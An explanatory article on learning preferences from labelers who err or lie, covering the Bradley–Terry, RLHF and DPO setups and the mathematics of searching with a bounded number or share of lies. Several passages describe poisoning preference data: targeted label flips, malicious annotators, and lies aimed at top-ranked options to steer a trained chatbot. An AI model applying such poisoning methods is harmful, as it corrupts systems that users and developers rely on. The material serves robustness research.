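# Preference elicitation when some labelers answer wrongly on purpose or in a consistent direction

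## What is the difference between a random, a systematic and an adversarial error?

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking them questions. Economists use it to learn how people weigh money now against money later. Companies that build AI chatbots use it on a much larger scale. They usually show a labeler, who may be a person or another program, two replies, ask which is better, and train the chatbot on the answers. Some of the labelers' mistakes are random and cancel out as answers accumulate, and the usual methods treat all mistakes this way. But other mistakes recur whenever a similar question comes up, and a few may come from someone who wants the wrong result.

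Suppose a labeler reads two summaries of the same news article. Summary A is short and accurate. Summary B is twice as long and contains a figure that is not in the article. A is better by the labeler's own standards, but the recorded answer is B.

Suppose a labeler wrongly picks text B over text A. A random error occurs by chance, independently of the other answers. The labeler may have clicked the wrong button, for example, and would probably pick A if asked again tomorrow. A systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of question comes up. If B is longer and the labeler tends to mistake length for thoroughness, B will win again tomorrow, and longer texts will win in the next hundred pairs too. Collecting more answers then only strengthens the learner's conclusion that length is good. An adversarial error is a wrong answer given on purpose to influence the finished system. A labeler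 who wants the system to invent figures can answer honestly on most pairs and give false answers only on the few comparisons that decide how it treats made-up numbers.

Whether an error is random, systematic or adversarial, the learner receives the same single bit. It can distinguish the three only by using the other answers and prior assumptions about where errors come from. Much of the mathematics in this area consists of stating those assumptions precisely.

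### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A comparison is a question about which of two options is better. The learner uses comparisons to estimate a reward function, which gives each option a number meant to represent how good the person finds it. Goal inference means recovering that function from a person's answers or behaviour. An answer is wrong when it favours the option with the lower reward.

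The usual link between answers and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as follows for two options *i* and *j* with rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where} \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the chance that the labeler prefers *i*. If summary A has reward 2 and summary B has reward 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the labeler picks A about 73 times in 100. With a gap of 3, the labeler picks A about 95 times in 100, and with a gap of 0.1, the labeler is nearly as likely to pick B as A. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

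The model therefore allows for wrong answers and uses them to estimate the gap between two options. A labeler who never erred would reveal only that A beats B, but the learner can infer from 27 wrong answers in 100 that the gap is 1 and not 3. This works because the errors follow a known law. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) discusses one process that would produce such a law, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it crosses a threshold for one of them. If the experimenter ignores response times, the choices follow the logit model, which is the economists' name for the same formula. This process describes a labeler who hesitates between the options, so it doesn't cover one who answers without hesitation.

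### What training does with the answers

To train a chatbot, developers often first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to output a single numerical score for each reply instead of text. They adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting it this way pushes the chosen reply's score above the rejected one's.

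Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds one step before this and one after. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons of its replies and fit the reward model. Finally, they have the language model write new replies, score these with the reward model, and train the language model to write replies that score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its version before this final step, because the reward model is only accurate on text like the text that labelers judged.

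Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best language model under the RLHF objective already encodes a reward, namely how much more likely it makes a reply than the starting model does. Using this reward in the Bradley–Terry formula makes it possible to train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. The update gives the most weight to comparisons where the model's current ranking disagrees with the label, which is sensible when the labels are right but also gives heavy weight to a labeler's lie about an obvious case.

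### The error models

The mildest assumption is that errors are independent random flips, where every answer has the same probability *p*, below one half, of being false, regardless of the question or earlier answers. Such flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If the labeler would pick A with probability 0.73 and one answer in ten is then flipped, A appears in about 68% of the labels, as if the gap in reward were 0.78 instead of 1. Real reward models behave roughly like this. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies shrank more, halving once about 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for another.

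Repeating a comparison also works against independent flips. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) explains that the majority answer is then correct with high probability. This depends on the flips being independent. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) treats errors that fall at random across pairs but never change for a given pair, which probably better describes a person who has made up their mind. Repeating a comparison doesn't help in that case, but asking about other pairs still does.

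A flat error rate is not very realistic either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgments about chatbot replies, at 39% of comparisons, with more disagreement where the prompt is complex or ambiguous. Some of that is presumably honest difference of taste, which no such estimate can cleanly separate from error. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) give the example of a labeler who finds two clips of a simulated robot hard to compare because they look nearly identical or differ in a barely visible ball.

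Massart noise is the standard way to allow for this. The chance of error may vary from question to question but never exceeds a ceiling η, which is below one half. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) places it between uniform flips and a fully adversarial share of labels. In an equivalent description that the paper recalls, chance selects a share η of the answers, and an adversary then decides what those answers are. The adversary may lie on all of them, on none, or only on certain kinds of question, but cannot choose which answers are selected.

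Massart noise can be harder to handle than uniform flips at rate η, even though its error rate is never higher, because its errors can follow a pattern, and a method tuned to patternless errors can treat that pattern as signal. Li and colleagues tested RIME, a method for filtering out uniform flips, on errors tied to features of the clips. Its performance dropped badly in some settings, and methods with no filter did better in most. On a simulated walking task, however, errors tied to the force applied at the joints were easier to filter than uniform ones.

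Massart noise covers mild systematic error, where the probability of a wrong answer on every pair stays below a fixed limit under one half. If a labeler who mistakes length for thoroughness is wrong more often than right on pairs where the longer text is worse, that limit no longer holds, and the majority of repeated answers settles on the wrong option.

The next models don't use probability. They set a lie budget *k*, meaning that at most *k* answers are false, but any of the answers could be the false ones. A "lie" here is any false answer, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and a guarantee has to hold for the worst possible placement of the lies. This is the setting of the Rényi–Ulam game, a version of twenty questions with a liar. Repetition works again, but for a different reason. If a question gets the same answer more than *k* times, that answer must be true, because otherwise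 there would be more than *k* lies. *Robust and adaptive search* (2017) notes that a searcher who knows the budget can repeat every step of an ordinary search and take the majority answer.

That requires adaptive questioning, or at least a chance to plan the repeats, and a learner given a finished dataset can do neither. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this case for DPO. An attacker reverses up to *K* labels in a fixed set of comparisons, possibly choosing them to steer the trained model towards a particular behaviour. The learner knows an upper limit on the number of reversed labels but not which ones they are.

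A fixed budget of lies favors the learner when the questioning is long. A lie fraction *r* instead lets the number of lies grow with the number of answers, and *The entropy of lies* (2018) lists two versions. In the first, at most a share *r* of all the answers can be false, so the liar can tell all the permitted lies at the start. In the second, lies can never exceed a share *r* of the answers given so far. *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* (2018) describes both as intermediate between the fixed budget and random error, and adds that the second version doesn't require the learner to set the number of questions in advance. Under either version, repeating a question may help the learner, but each extra answer also raises the number of lies allowed.

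With several labelers, it makes more sense to count malicious labelers than wrong answers. A malicious labeler may give any answer, know the learner's algorithm and coordinate with others. Researchers call such labelers Byzantine. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of annotators for a content-moderation system who mark hate speech as desirable so that the system learns to let it through. Asking such a labeler again doesn't help, but asking someone else may.

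*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines strategic labelers as people who misreport to pull the final policy (the rule by which the trained system acts) towards their own reward function. In the paper's model, the labeler adopts a false reward function and then answers according to Bradley–Terry. The answers look exactly like those of an honest person with different tastes, so a filter for noisy data can't detect them. A strategic labeler tells the truth when lying would gain them nothing, so they are not a stronger adversary than a malicious labeler. But every labeler may be strategic at once, whereas defences against malicious labelers assume that some are honest. The hope is to find strategyproof rules, under which labelers gain nothing by lying.

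The remaining errors are those that all labelers share. Lambert lists several found in preference data: labelers favour longer replies, replies that flatter them, and certain kinds of formatting and openings. Labelers can make these errors without lying. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from AI models have low noise and high bias. If so, using a model instead of people replaces errors that average out with errors that do not. Replacing one labeler with another who has the same bias does not help either.

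| Error model | Who or what chooses the errors | What the learner knows in advance | Does asking again help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random flips | Chance, at one rate for all questions | The rate, or that it is below one half | Yes, unless errors stick to a pair |
| Massart noise | Chance, at a rate that varies by question | A ceiling on the rate, below one half | Yes, if each repeat is a fresh draw |
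| Lie budget | An adversary | The greatest number of lies, *k* | Yes, because lies run out; impossible with a finished dataset |
| Lie fraction | An adversary | The greatest share of lies, *r* | Partly, since more answers allow more lies |
| Malicious labelers | The labelers, perhaps together | Usually a limit on how many are malicious | Only by asking other labelers |
| Strategic labelers | Each labeler, for their own benefit | That labelers want to sway the outcome | No; changing what they gain may |
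| Errors shared by everyone | Nobody; a common habit or blind spot | Often nothing | No, whoever answers |

Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots from comparisons whose true answers they knew, and corrupted the answers in three ways: by chance, mostly on close pairs; by imitating a short-sighted labeler who attends mainly to the end of a clip; and by reversing the pairs where the better option was clearest. They scored each robot by its reward as a share of what it reaches when trained on the true reward function. With standard training and the harshest setting of each kind of error, the HalfCheetah robot scored 0.79 under chance errors, 0.69 under short-sighted ones and 0.09 under reversals of clear pairs. The Ant robot scored 0.53, 0.77 and 0.21. Each kind of error had its own severity scale, so the harshest settings are not equivalent. Still, the Bradley–Terry formula would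 lead one to expect the low scores under reversals, because it treats a wrong answer on a clear pair as nearly impossible, and the fitted rewards have to change a lot to fit one.

### Identifying, estimating and choosing

Guarantees in this field cover different things and are easy to confuse. The strictest requires the learner to identify the one true goal among *N* candidates, and a near miss counts as a failure.

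A looser goal is to approximate the target. Echenique and colleagues, for example, assume that a person's preferences follow a formula with unknown parameters, and they bound how far the estimated parameters can be from the true ones. When they applied this method to choices between sooner and later payments, the estimates predicted new choices with an average error of 6%.

The remaining goal is to choose a good option or policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure success by suboptimality, the difference in average benefit to the labelers between the best available policy and the one the learner picks. A learner can do well on this measure with rather little information about the reward function.

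Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons cannot determine a reward function exactly. If any constant is added to the reward of every reply to a given prompt, labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry model will answer just as before. The best policy under the RLHF objective also stays the same, so failing to identify the exact reward function does no harm here.

A learner can estimate rewards accurately on average and still make a bad choice. Suppose it gets the rewards of a hundred candidate summaries exactly right, except that it rates the summary with the invented figure three points too high. The average error is only 0.03, but if those three points lift that summary to the top of the list, the learner picks it. Errors of the same size among summaries that stay far down the list would not change the choice, so an adversary who can tell only a few lies and cares about the outcome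 will aim them at the top of the list.

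## How many questions find the target when up to k answers are lies?

The mathematics of searching with a limited number of lies began with a guessing game. In his 1976 autobiography, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam imagined someone who thinks of a number between one and a million and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If every answer is true, twenty questions are enough, because each can halve the remaining numbers and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Ulam asked how many questions are needed if the person may lie once or twice. Alfréd Rényi had described a similar game in 1961, with a given percentage of wrong answers, so the Rényi–Ulam game is named after both men.

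In preference elicitation, the numbers in the game stand for candidate reward functions. The learner has a list of *N* of them, one of which is the labeler's. Asking whether summary A is better than summary B splits the list into the functions that favour A and those that favour B. The game lets the learner ask about any split, but real comparisons seldom do, so a learner who asks people about summaries needs at least as many questions as given below, and often more.

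### Lies and flipped bits

Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a line that may flip up to *k* bits, and she sees each bit as Bob receives it, a setup called noiseless feedback. *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* (2024) explains why this is the same problem as searching with lies. Before each bit, Bob in effect asks a yes-or-no question about the message. Alice sends the true answer, and a flipped bit turns it into a lie. Alice knows which question comes next because she has seen everything Bob has received. Any questioning strategy that finds the target despite up to *k* lies therefore gives a code that corrects up to *k* flipped bits, and vice versa.

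Without feedback, Bob has to fix all his questions in advance. This gives an ordinary error-correcting code, in which the true answers for any two messages must differ in at least 2*k* + 1 places. A labeler who answers questions one at a time provides the feedback automatically, since they know what they have already said.

Berlekamp studied this as a communication problem in *Block coding with noiseless feedback* (1964), twelve years before Ulam's book came out. In *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, Rivest, Meyer and colleagues credit the link between the two problems to two earlier papers, one of them the unpublished "The Mathematics of Watergate".

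### The counting bound

Suppose a learner has a strategy that always finds the target among *N* candidates in *u* questions, despite up to *k* lies. The strategy determines each question from the earlier answers, so the target and the positions of the lies determine the whole sequence of yes and no answers.

Different choices always produce different sequences. If two targets led to the same sequence, the learner couldn't tell which one to name. If the target is the same but the lies fall in different places, the two games run identically up to the first place where only one of them has a lie, and there the answers differ. There are $\binom{u}{i}$ ways to place exactly *i* lies among *u* answers, and only $2^u$ sequences of yeses and noes exist, so

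$$2^u \ge N \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{u}{i}.$$

With one lie the sum is *u* + 1. For a million candidates and 24 questions, the learner would need 25 million different sequences, but only about 16.8 million exist. With 25 questions the learner needs 26 million and has about 33.6 million. The same arithmetic gives lower bounds of 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three.

Here, known strategies reach the lower bound. In *Solution of Ulam's Problem on Binary Search with Four Lies*, Auletta, Negro and Parlati credit Pelc with the solution for one lie; Czyzowicz, Mundici and Pelc for two; and Negro and Sereno for three. They give a 37-question strategy for four lies and 2²⁰ candidates, slightly more than the million in Ulam's problem. The counting bound rules out 36 questions for a list of that size.

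| Lies allowed, *k* | Counting bound for a million candidates | Fewest questions that work | Repeating each question until one answer has come up *k* + 1 times | Repeating each question 2*k* + 1 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 41 | 60 |
| 2 | 29 | 29 | 62 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 33 | 83 | 140 |

Repetition takes many questions because it protects each of the 20 answers against *k* lies, even though the labeler has only *k* lies for the whole game. The learner can save many questions by no longer repeating a question once one answer has come up *k* + 1 times. Each lie then adds only one question to the total, but the learner must still ask every question at least *k* + 1 times.

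### Berlekamp's weights

The counting bound doesn't tell the learner what to ask. For that, Berlekamp gave each candidate a weight. The learner keeps a tally for each candidate of how many answers so far would be lies if that candidate were the target, and drops it when the tally passes *k*. If *q* questions remain, a candidate with a tally of *i* has weight

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-i} \binom{q}{j},$$

which is the number of ways the labeler could still place lies if that candidate were the target. A candidate that agrees with every answer so far has a large weight, and one that has used up its lies has weight 1.

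Ellis, Ponomarenko and Yan (2004) recall in *The Rényi-Ulam Pathological Liar Game with a Fixed Number of Lies* that, for any question, the total weight after a yes plus the total weight after a no equals the total weight before the question. A labeler playing to win can therefore always choose an answer that keeps at least half the weight, and the learner's best question is one that leaves the same weight after either answer. When no questions remain, every surviving candidate has weight 1, so the learner needs the total to have fallen to 1. Halving the starting weight of *N* fresh candidates *u* times gives the counting bound again.

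In *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, Osthus and Watkinson (2008) use the weights to find one number in a million with 25 questions. The learner spends the first 20 questions asking for the number's binary digits. One number then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one, because any one answer could be the lie. With five questions left, the number that fits every answer has weight 6 and the others have weight 1 each, for a total of 26. The learner adds six dummy candidates to bring the total to 32, or 2⁵.

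The learner next asks whether the target is among the favourite and 11 of the 26 others. If the labeler says yes, the favourite (now with weight 5) and those 11 remain, for a total of 16. If the labeler says no, the other 15 remain along with the favourite, which now has weight 1, so the total is again 16. After a no, the labeler has already lied once whichever remaining candidate is the target, so four ordinary halving questions finish the search. After a yes, the learner asks about the favourite and 4 of the 11, which brings the total to 8 whatever the answer, and continues in the same way.

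The learner can't always halve the total weight exactly. With five candidates, one lie and five questions, the total weight is 5 × 6 = 30, which is below the limit of 32, but five fresh candidates can't be split equally. If the learner asks about two of them and the labeler says no, three are still fresh, with weight 5 each, and two have weight 1. The total is then 17, more than the 16 that four questions can handle. Osthus and Watkinson give six questions as the minimum for five candidates. Such rounding problems hardly matter in long games. Ellis and colleagues cite a theorem by Joel Spencer that, for any fixed *k* and large enough *u*, the longest list the learner can search falls short of the counting bound by at most a constant number of candidates.

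A labeler needs little skill to exploit a total weight that is too high. In the lecture slides *LIAR!*, Spencer (2003) suggests trying the game with 100 candidates, ten questions and one lie. The total weight is 100 × 11 = 1,100, but ten questions can handle only 1,024. If the labeler tosses a coin for every answer, an average of 1,100/1,024 candidates survive, whatever the learner asks. That average is above one, so at least two candidates must sometimes survive. Neither player has hidden information that matters, so one of them must have a strategy that always wins. It must be the labeler, because coin tosses can defeat any strategy the learner uses.

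### How the cost grows

For any *N* and *k*, Rivest and colleagues proved that the number of questions needed in the worst case is

$$\log N + k \log\log N + O(k \log k),$$

where the logarithms are to base 2 and the last term is at most a constant times *k* log *k*. The first term is the cost of finding the target with honest answers. The second comes from the lies, because by the end of the game the learner knows which answers were false as well as what the target is. Picking out one position among roughly log *N* answers takes about log log *N* bits. For a million candidates, log *N* is 19.9 and log log *N* is 4.3, so the first two terms give 24.2, 28.6 and 32.9 for one, two and three lies. Rounded up, these are the exact answers in the table, though that is partly luck, since the calculation ignores the last term.

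Their strategy uses only threshold questions, such as "Is the number at most 500,000?". They first solve a version in which the target is a point on a line. The learner slides the threshold along the line until a yes and a no would leave equal weight, which is always possible because the weights change smoothly as the threshold moves. At the end, the remaining points may lie in several intervals, but *k* more questions always reduce them to one, so the strategy never needs more than *k* questions beyond the counting bound. For a million candidates, it takes at most 26 questions against one lie, 31 against two and 36 against three.

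When *k* is large, the *k* log *k* term makes the formula overestimate the number of questions needed. Long (1992) reanalysed the same strategy in *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle* and showed that it needs at most 8 ln *N* + 5*k* + 1 questions, which is of order log *N* + *k*. For a million candidates and 1,000 lies, this is about 5,100 questions, while repeating each of 20 questions 2,001 times takes 40,020. Long's bound holds when the learner knows the maximum number of lies in advance. The problem is harder when that maximum grows with the number of questions.

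The number of questions has to grow at least in proportion to *k*, even with only two candidates. *Lower bounds for finding the maximum and minimum elements with k lies* (Pálvölgyi, 2011) gives a short proof. The labeler can answer the first *k* questions as if the target were candidate *x* and the next *k* as if it were candidate *y*. Whichever candidate is the target, the labeler has then told at most *k* lies, so both are still possible after 2*k* questions and the learner has to ask at least one more. For example, if up to ten answers may be false, the learner has to ask at least 21 questions to find out whether summary A is better than summary B.

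### How a binary search can detect a lie

*The entropy of lies* describes a search that needs about as few questions as that of Rivest and colleagues but works quite differently. The learner runs an ordinary binary search, trusts each answer at first, and backtracks when later answers look suspicious.

Suppose the target is 300,000, on a list from 0 to 1,048,575. The learner asks whether it is below 524,288, and the labeler falsely says no. The learner moves to the upper half and asks whether the target is below 786,432, then 655,360, then 589,824. The true answer is yes every time, and the search closes in on 524,288 from above. If the labeler never lied, about half the answers would be yes, and the chance of *r* yeses in a row would be 2⁻ʳ. So one no followed by a long run of yeses suggests that the no was a lie.

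To make this work for every target, the learner places the candidates along a line with a random shift. Without it, an honest search for 524,288 itself would always produce the same suspicious run. With it, the true answers for any given target behave like coin tosses after the first question. The search then goes as follows:

1. Ask whether the target is in the lower half of the remaining interval, and move to the half that the answer indicates.
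2. If an answer at question *d* is followed by about log *d* answers that all go the other way, return to question *d* and ask it again.
3. Continue from there with the new answer. If the labeler has given the same answer to that question *k* + 1 times, accept it as true.
4. When one candidate remains, ask repeatedly whether it is the target. Accept it after *k* + 1 yeses, and go back to searching if the noes ever outnumber the yeses.

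The labeler might try to hide a lie by interrupting the run of yes answers with another false no. But the true answers after the second lie are also all yes, so the learner catches and corrects that lie first. The run after the first lie then continues. The learner therefore corrects the lies in reverse order.

A run of log *d* answers is long enough that honest labelers cause only a constant number of false alarms on average over the whole search. It's also short enough that each lie wastes only about log *d* questions before the learner notices it. Since *d* is at most around log *N*, that is about log log *N* questions per lie, as in the formula of Rivest and colleagues. The paper also gives a simpler version that waits for longer runs and repeats every suspicious question 2*k* + 1 times, which adds on the order of *k*² questions.

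This search can also use prior knowledge. The learner gives longer segments of the line to goals it thinks are more likely, and so reaches them sooner. A target with probability *p* takes about log(1/*p*) + *k* log log(1/*p*) questions on average. A one-in-a-thousand goal takes about ten questions plus 3.3 per lie, and a one-in-a-million goal takes about twenty plus 4.3 per lie. *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle* (2026) starts from the same formula to study how to predict a sequence one symbol at a time. If the learner's probabilities are wrong, the search still finds the target but takes longer, with an average delay that depends on how far those probabilities are from the true ones.

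For preference elicitation, it may matter more that the number of questions depends mostly on how many lies the labeler actually tells. A learner who allows for *k* = 20 lies to be safe, and then meets an honest labeler, asks on the order of *k* extra questions but avoids the *k* log log *N* term. Nobody knows how many wrong answers a real labeler will give, so the learner will usually have to set *k* too high.

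### Finding the best option

Often the learner only needs to find the best of *n* options, not the labeler's whole reward function. With honest answers, *n* − 1 comparisons are enough, because each one eliminates an option. Ravikumar, Ganesan and Lakshmanan (1987) proved in *On selecting the largest element in spite of erroneous information* that with up to *k* lies, the learner needs exactly (*k* + 1)*n* − 1 comparisons in the worst case.

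A knockout tournament finds the best of *n* options in at most (*k* + 1)*n* − 1 comparisons when up to *k* answers are lies. The learner compares two options until one has won *k* + 1 times, drops the other, and repeats until one option is left. This takes (*k* + 1)(*n* − 1) comparisons, plus at most one more for each of the *k* lies.

Pálvölgyi extends the argument about two candidates to show that no method can guarantee finding the best option with fewer comparisons. The labeler answers the first (*k* + 1)(*n* − 1) − 1 comparisons truthfully, according to some fixed ranking. The learner can exclude an option only after it loses *k* + 1 times, since *k* losses could all be lies. These comparisons are too few to exclude every option except the top one, so some other option could still be the best. The labeler answers the next *k* comparisons as if that other option were the best. If the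 top option is the best, only these *k* answers can be lies. If the other option is the best, only its earlier losses can be lies, and there are at most *k* of them. Either option could still be the best, so the learner needs at least *k* + 1 comparisons after the first batch, which brings the total to at least (*k* + 1)*n* − 1.

With three summaries and at most one lie, the formula gives five comparisons. Suppose the labeler says twice that A is better than B and once that A is better than C. C has lost only once, so it may still be the best. The learner compares A and C again, and the labeler picks C. One of the two answers about A and C must be the lie. Whichever summary wins a third comparison between them is the best, because a single lie can't account for both of its wins.

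Lies add many more questions here than in the search for a number. With 100 options and ten lies, the learner needs 1,099 comparisons, instead of 99 without lies. An answer in the number game can count against half the candidates at once, but a comparison counts against only the loser, and each of the 99 options other than the best has to lose 11 times.

The learner needs far fewer questions if lies can go in only one direction. Suppose the learner asks "Is A better than B?", and a yes is always true but a no may be false. The learner can ask about a pair in both directions, and the first yes gives the true order. If both answers are no, the labeler has used one of its *k* lies. This method takes at most 2*n* + 2*k* − 2 questions for *n* options. Ravikumar and colleagues reduce this to 2*n* + 2*k* − 4, which is 216 for 100 options and ten lies. One-sided lies help much less in the number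 game, where Rivest and colleagues found that the number of questions stays at log *N* + *k* log log *N* plus a term of order *k* log *k*.

### Ranking all the options

A full ranking of *n* summaries takes on the order of *n* log *n* + *kn* comparisons. Long's method adds the summaries to a ranked list one at a time. It finds the place for each new summary by searching with threshold questions, which compare it with a summary already on the list. Each of the *n* searches takes on the order of log *n* + *k* comparisons.

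The *n* log *n* part is necessary even with honest answers. The *kn* part is necessary too. Only direct comparisons can show which of two neighbouring options in the ranking is higher, because comparisons with any third option come out the same either way. The learner therefore needs at least *k* + 1 answers for each of the *n* − 1 neighbouring pairs. Long points out that once *k* is at least of order log *n*, ranking all the options takes only a constant factor more questions than finding the best one.

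Finding both the best and the worst option also takes few comparisons, since each comparison is evidence that the loser isn't the best and that the winner isn't the worst. *Minimum and maximum against k lies* (Hoffmann, Matoušek and colleagues, 2010) gives a method that uses (*k* + 1 + *C*)*n* comparisons plus a term of order *k*³, where the constant *C* is below about 10. In the simplest version, the learner divides the options into groups of *k* and sorts each group as if all the answers were true, then checks every neighbouring pair *k* + 1 times and starts the group again if an answer contradicts the order. Only a lie can cause a restart, so there are at most *k* restarts, and each affects a single group. Pálvölgyi proved that the learner needs at least roughly (*k* + 1.5)*n* comparisons.

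All these results count every false answer as a separate lie, even when the learner repeats a question. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that this is necessary because, if a labeler could answer the same comparison wrongly every time and have it count as one lie, no number of comparisons would be sure to find the right option. Labelers who mistake length for thoroughness may almost always repeat their wrong answer, and the tournament drops the better summary after *k* + 1 of them.

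Dang and Huang (2024), in *Robust Max Selection*, study a model that may fit such cases better. They assume that *k* of the options are corrupted, and that any comparison involving a corrupted option can come out either way, however often the learner repeats it. The answers may even form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The learner must find the best uncorrupted option without knowing which options are corrupted.

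## What share of lies can be survived, and does the kind of question matter?

A learner can always overcome a fixed number of lies by asking enough questions. If the labeler may instead lie in a share *r* of the answers, the number of possible lies grows with the number of questions, and when *r* is above a certain threshold, no number of questions is enough.

*Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) gives the limits on *r*, the share of answers that may be lies, for a learner who may ask any yes–no question. If the labeler sees all the questions before answering any, the learner can succeed when *r* is below 1/4. If the learner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, the limit rises to 1/3. It rises to 1/2 if the share of lies must also stay within *r* at every point in the game. Below each limit, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to log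 *N*, where *N* is the number of candidates. Above it, the labeler can always keep at least two candidates possible, except on very short lists.

### Why batch questions fail above 1/4

A batch of *Q* questions is an error-correcting code, so it can survive a share *r* of lies only if the true answers for any two candidates differ on more than 2*rQ* questions. At *r* = 1/4 that is more than half of the questions, and the candidates in a long list can't all differ that much.

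A batch of 100 yes–no questions can separate four candidates, but not five, if 30 of the answers may be false. A question splits five candidates at best into two and three, which distinguishes 6 of the 10 pairs, so the average pair differs in at most 60 of the 100 answers. To tolerate 30 lies, every pair has to differ in at least 61. As the list of candidates grows, the best split comes closer to distinguishing only half of the pairs, which lowers the limit on the share of lies toward 1/4. Coding theorists call this argument the Plotkin bound.

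If less than 1/4 of the answers are lies, randomly chosen questions work. The true answers for any two candidates then differ on about half of the questions, and a number of questions proportional to log *N* is enough for this to hold for all pairs.

### Why adaptive questions fail at 1/3

The labeler can defeat an adaptive learner by keeping three candidates possible. The labeler gives whichever answer to each question is true for at least two of the three, so each answer counts as a lie for at most one. Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang (2022) restate the proof, which goes back to Berlekamp, in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback*.

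Suppose there are 30 questions and 10 answers may be false. The labeler continues until one candidate, say *c*, has 11 lies against it and another, say *b*, has 10. This rules out *c*. The labeler then answers as if *b* were the target, which adds no lies against *b*. Every remaining answer may count against *a*, but the lies against *b* and *c* took 21 questions and each earlier lie against *a* took another, so *a* ends with at most 9. Both *a* and *b* are therefore still possible. If the tallies never reach 11 and 10, at least two candidates still finish with 10 lies or fewer.

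Spencer and Winkler's strategy for the learner uses the same sum. The learner ranks the candidates by the number of lies each would imply, then asks whether the target is in an odd-numbered place in the ranking. Gupta and colleagues explain that the three lowest counts together grow by about one per question, whatever the labeler says. After *Q* questions they would add up to about *Q*, so the third-lowest would be at least about *Q*/3, and that candidate is ruled out if *r* is smaller than 1/3. The learner then asks questions that separate the last two candidates until one is ruled out too.

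Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991) note in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* that when *r* is 1/3 or above, the labeler can always prevent a certain identification if the list has five or more candidates. Shorter lists can still be solved because the number of lies allowed rounds down to a whole number. For example, at *r* = 1/3, two questions identify one of four candidates, because a third of two answers is less than one and the labeler therefore can't lie at all.

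People who label data usually get their questions in a few large rounds, so it matters how much the learner must adapt its questions to earlier answers. Gupta and colleagues proved that a constant number of rounds can bring the limit on the share of lies as close to 1/3 as one likes, though getting closer takes more rounds. For any fixed number of rounds, the limit stays strictly below 1/3. It stays at 1/4 if the learner uses fewer than on the order of log log *N* bits of information from earlier answers to choose its later questions.

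### Why the limit can rise to 1/2

The three-candidate attack requires the labeler to save lies for later or use them early. A labeler who must stay within the allowed share of lies after every answer has less freedom, and only two candidates matter. Suppose *r* = 1/2 and there are three candidates. The first answer must be true, since a single lie would exceed half of one answer, but it may leave two candidates, *x* and *y*. The labeler then alternates between answers that count against *x* and answers that count against *y*. Neither count ever exceeds half of the answers so far, so the learner never finds out which of the two is the target.

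If *r* is below 1/2, the learner can settle one question at a time by repeating it, but true answers allow the labeler to lie more later. After 100 true answers with *r* = 0.4, the labeler could answer the next question falsely 66 times in a row. Each new question therefore multiplies the total number of questions asked by about 1/(1 − *r*), and a binary search over *N* candidates that repeats its questions takes on the order of $N^{\log_2(1/(1-r))}$ questions. Dhagat and colleagues take this bound from a 1991 paper by Aslam and Dhagat. With 2²⁰ candidates and *r* = 0.4, it comes to roughly 27,000 questions, before any constant factor.

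Unrestricted questions were already known to do better, because the number needed is proportional to log *N*. *A Framework for Searching in Graphs in the Presence of Errors* later showed that threshold questions, such as "Is the number below 500?", can match this for every *r* below 1/2, which Dhagat and colleagues had thought unlikely. The same limit applies to ranking options by comparing them, a result that *The entropy of lies* attributes to Aigner.

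This assumes the lies are spread out, so it does not justify tolerating nearly half false answers. A malicious labeler has no reason to spread them out, and even an honest one may break the rule. With *r* = 0.1, for example, the first nine answers must all be true, but a labeler who makes independent random errors 10% of the time gets through nine answers without a mistake only 39% of the time.

### Questions about single digits and thresholds

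The limits of 1/4 and 1/3 assume that the learner can ask about any group of candidates. Dhagat and colleagues dropped this assumption. They numbered the candidates and compared threshold questions with bit questions, which ask for one binary digit of the target's number.

Both are very weak in a batch. The labeler can pick one question, answer it yes half the time and no the other half, and answer everything else consistently. The *rQ* lies allowed are enough for this unless the learner has asked that question more than 2*rQ* times. With *r* = 0.1, each different question therefore has to take up about a fifth of the batch, so the batch can hold only five different questions. For example, with 25 questions and two lies, the learner can ask five different questions five times each.

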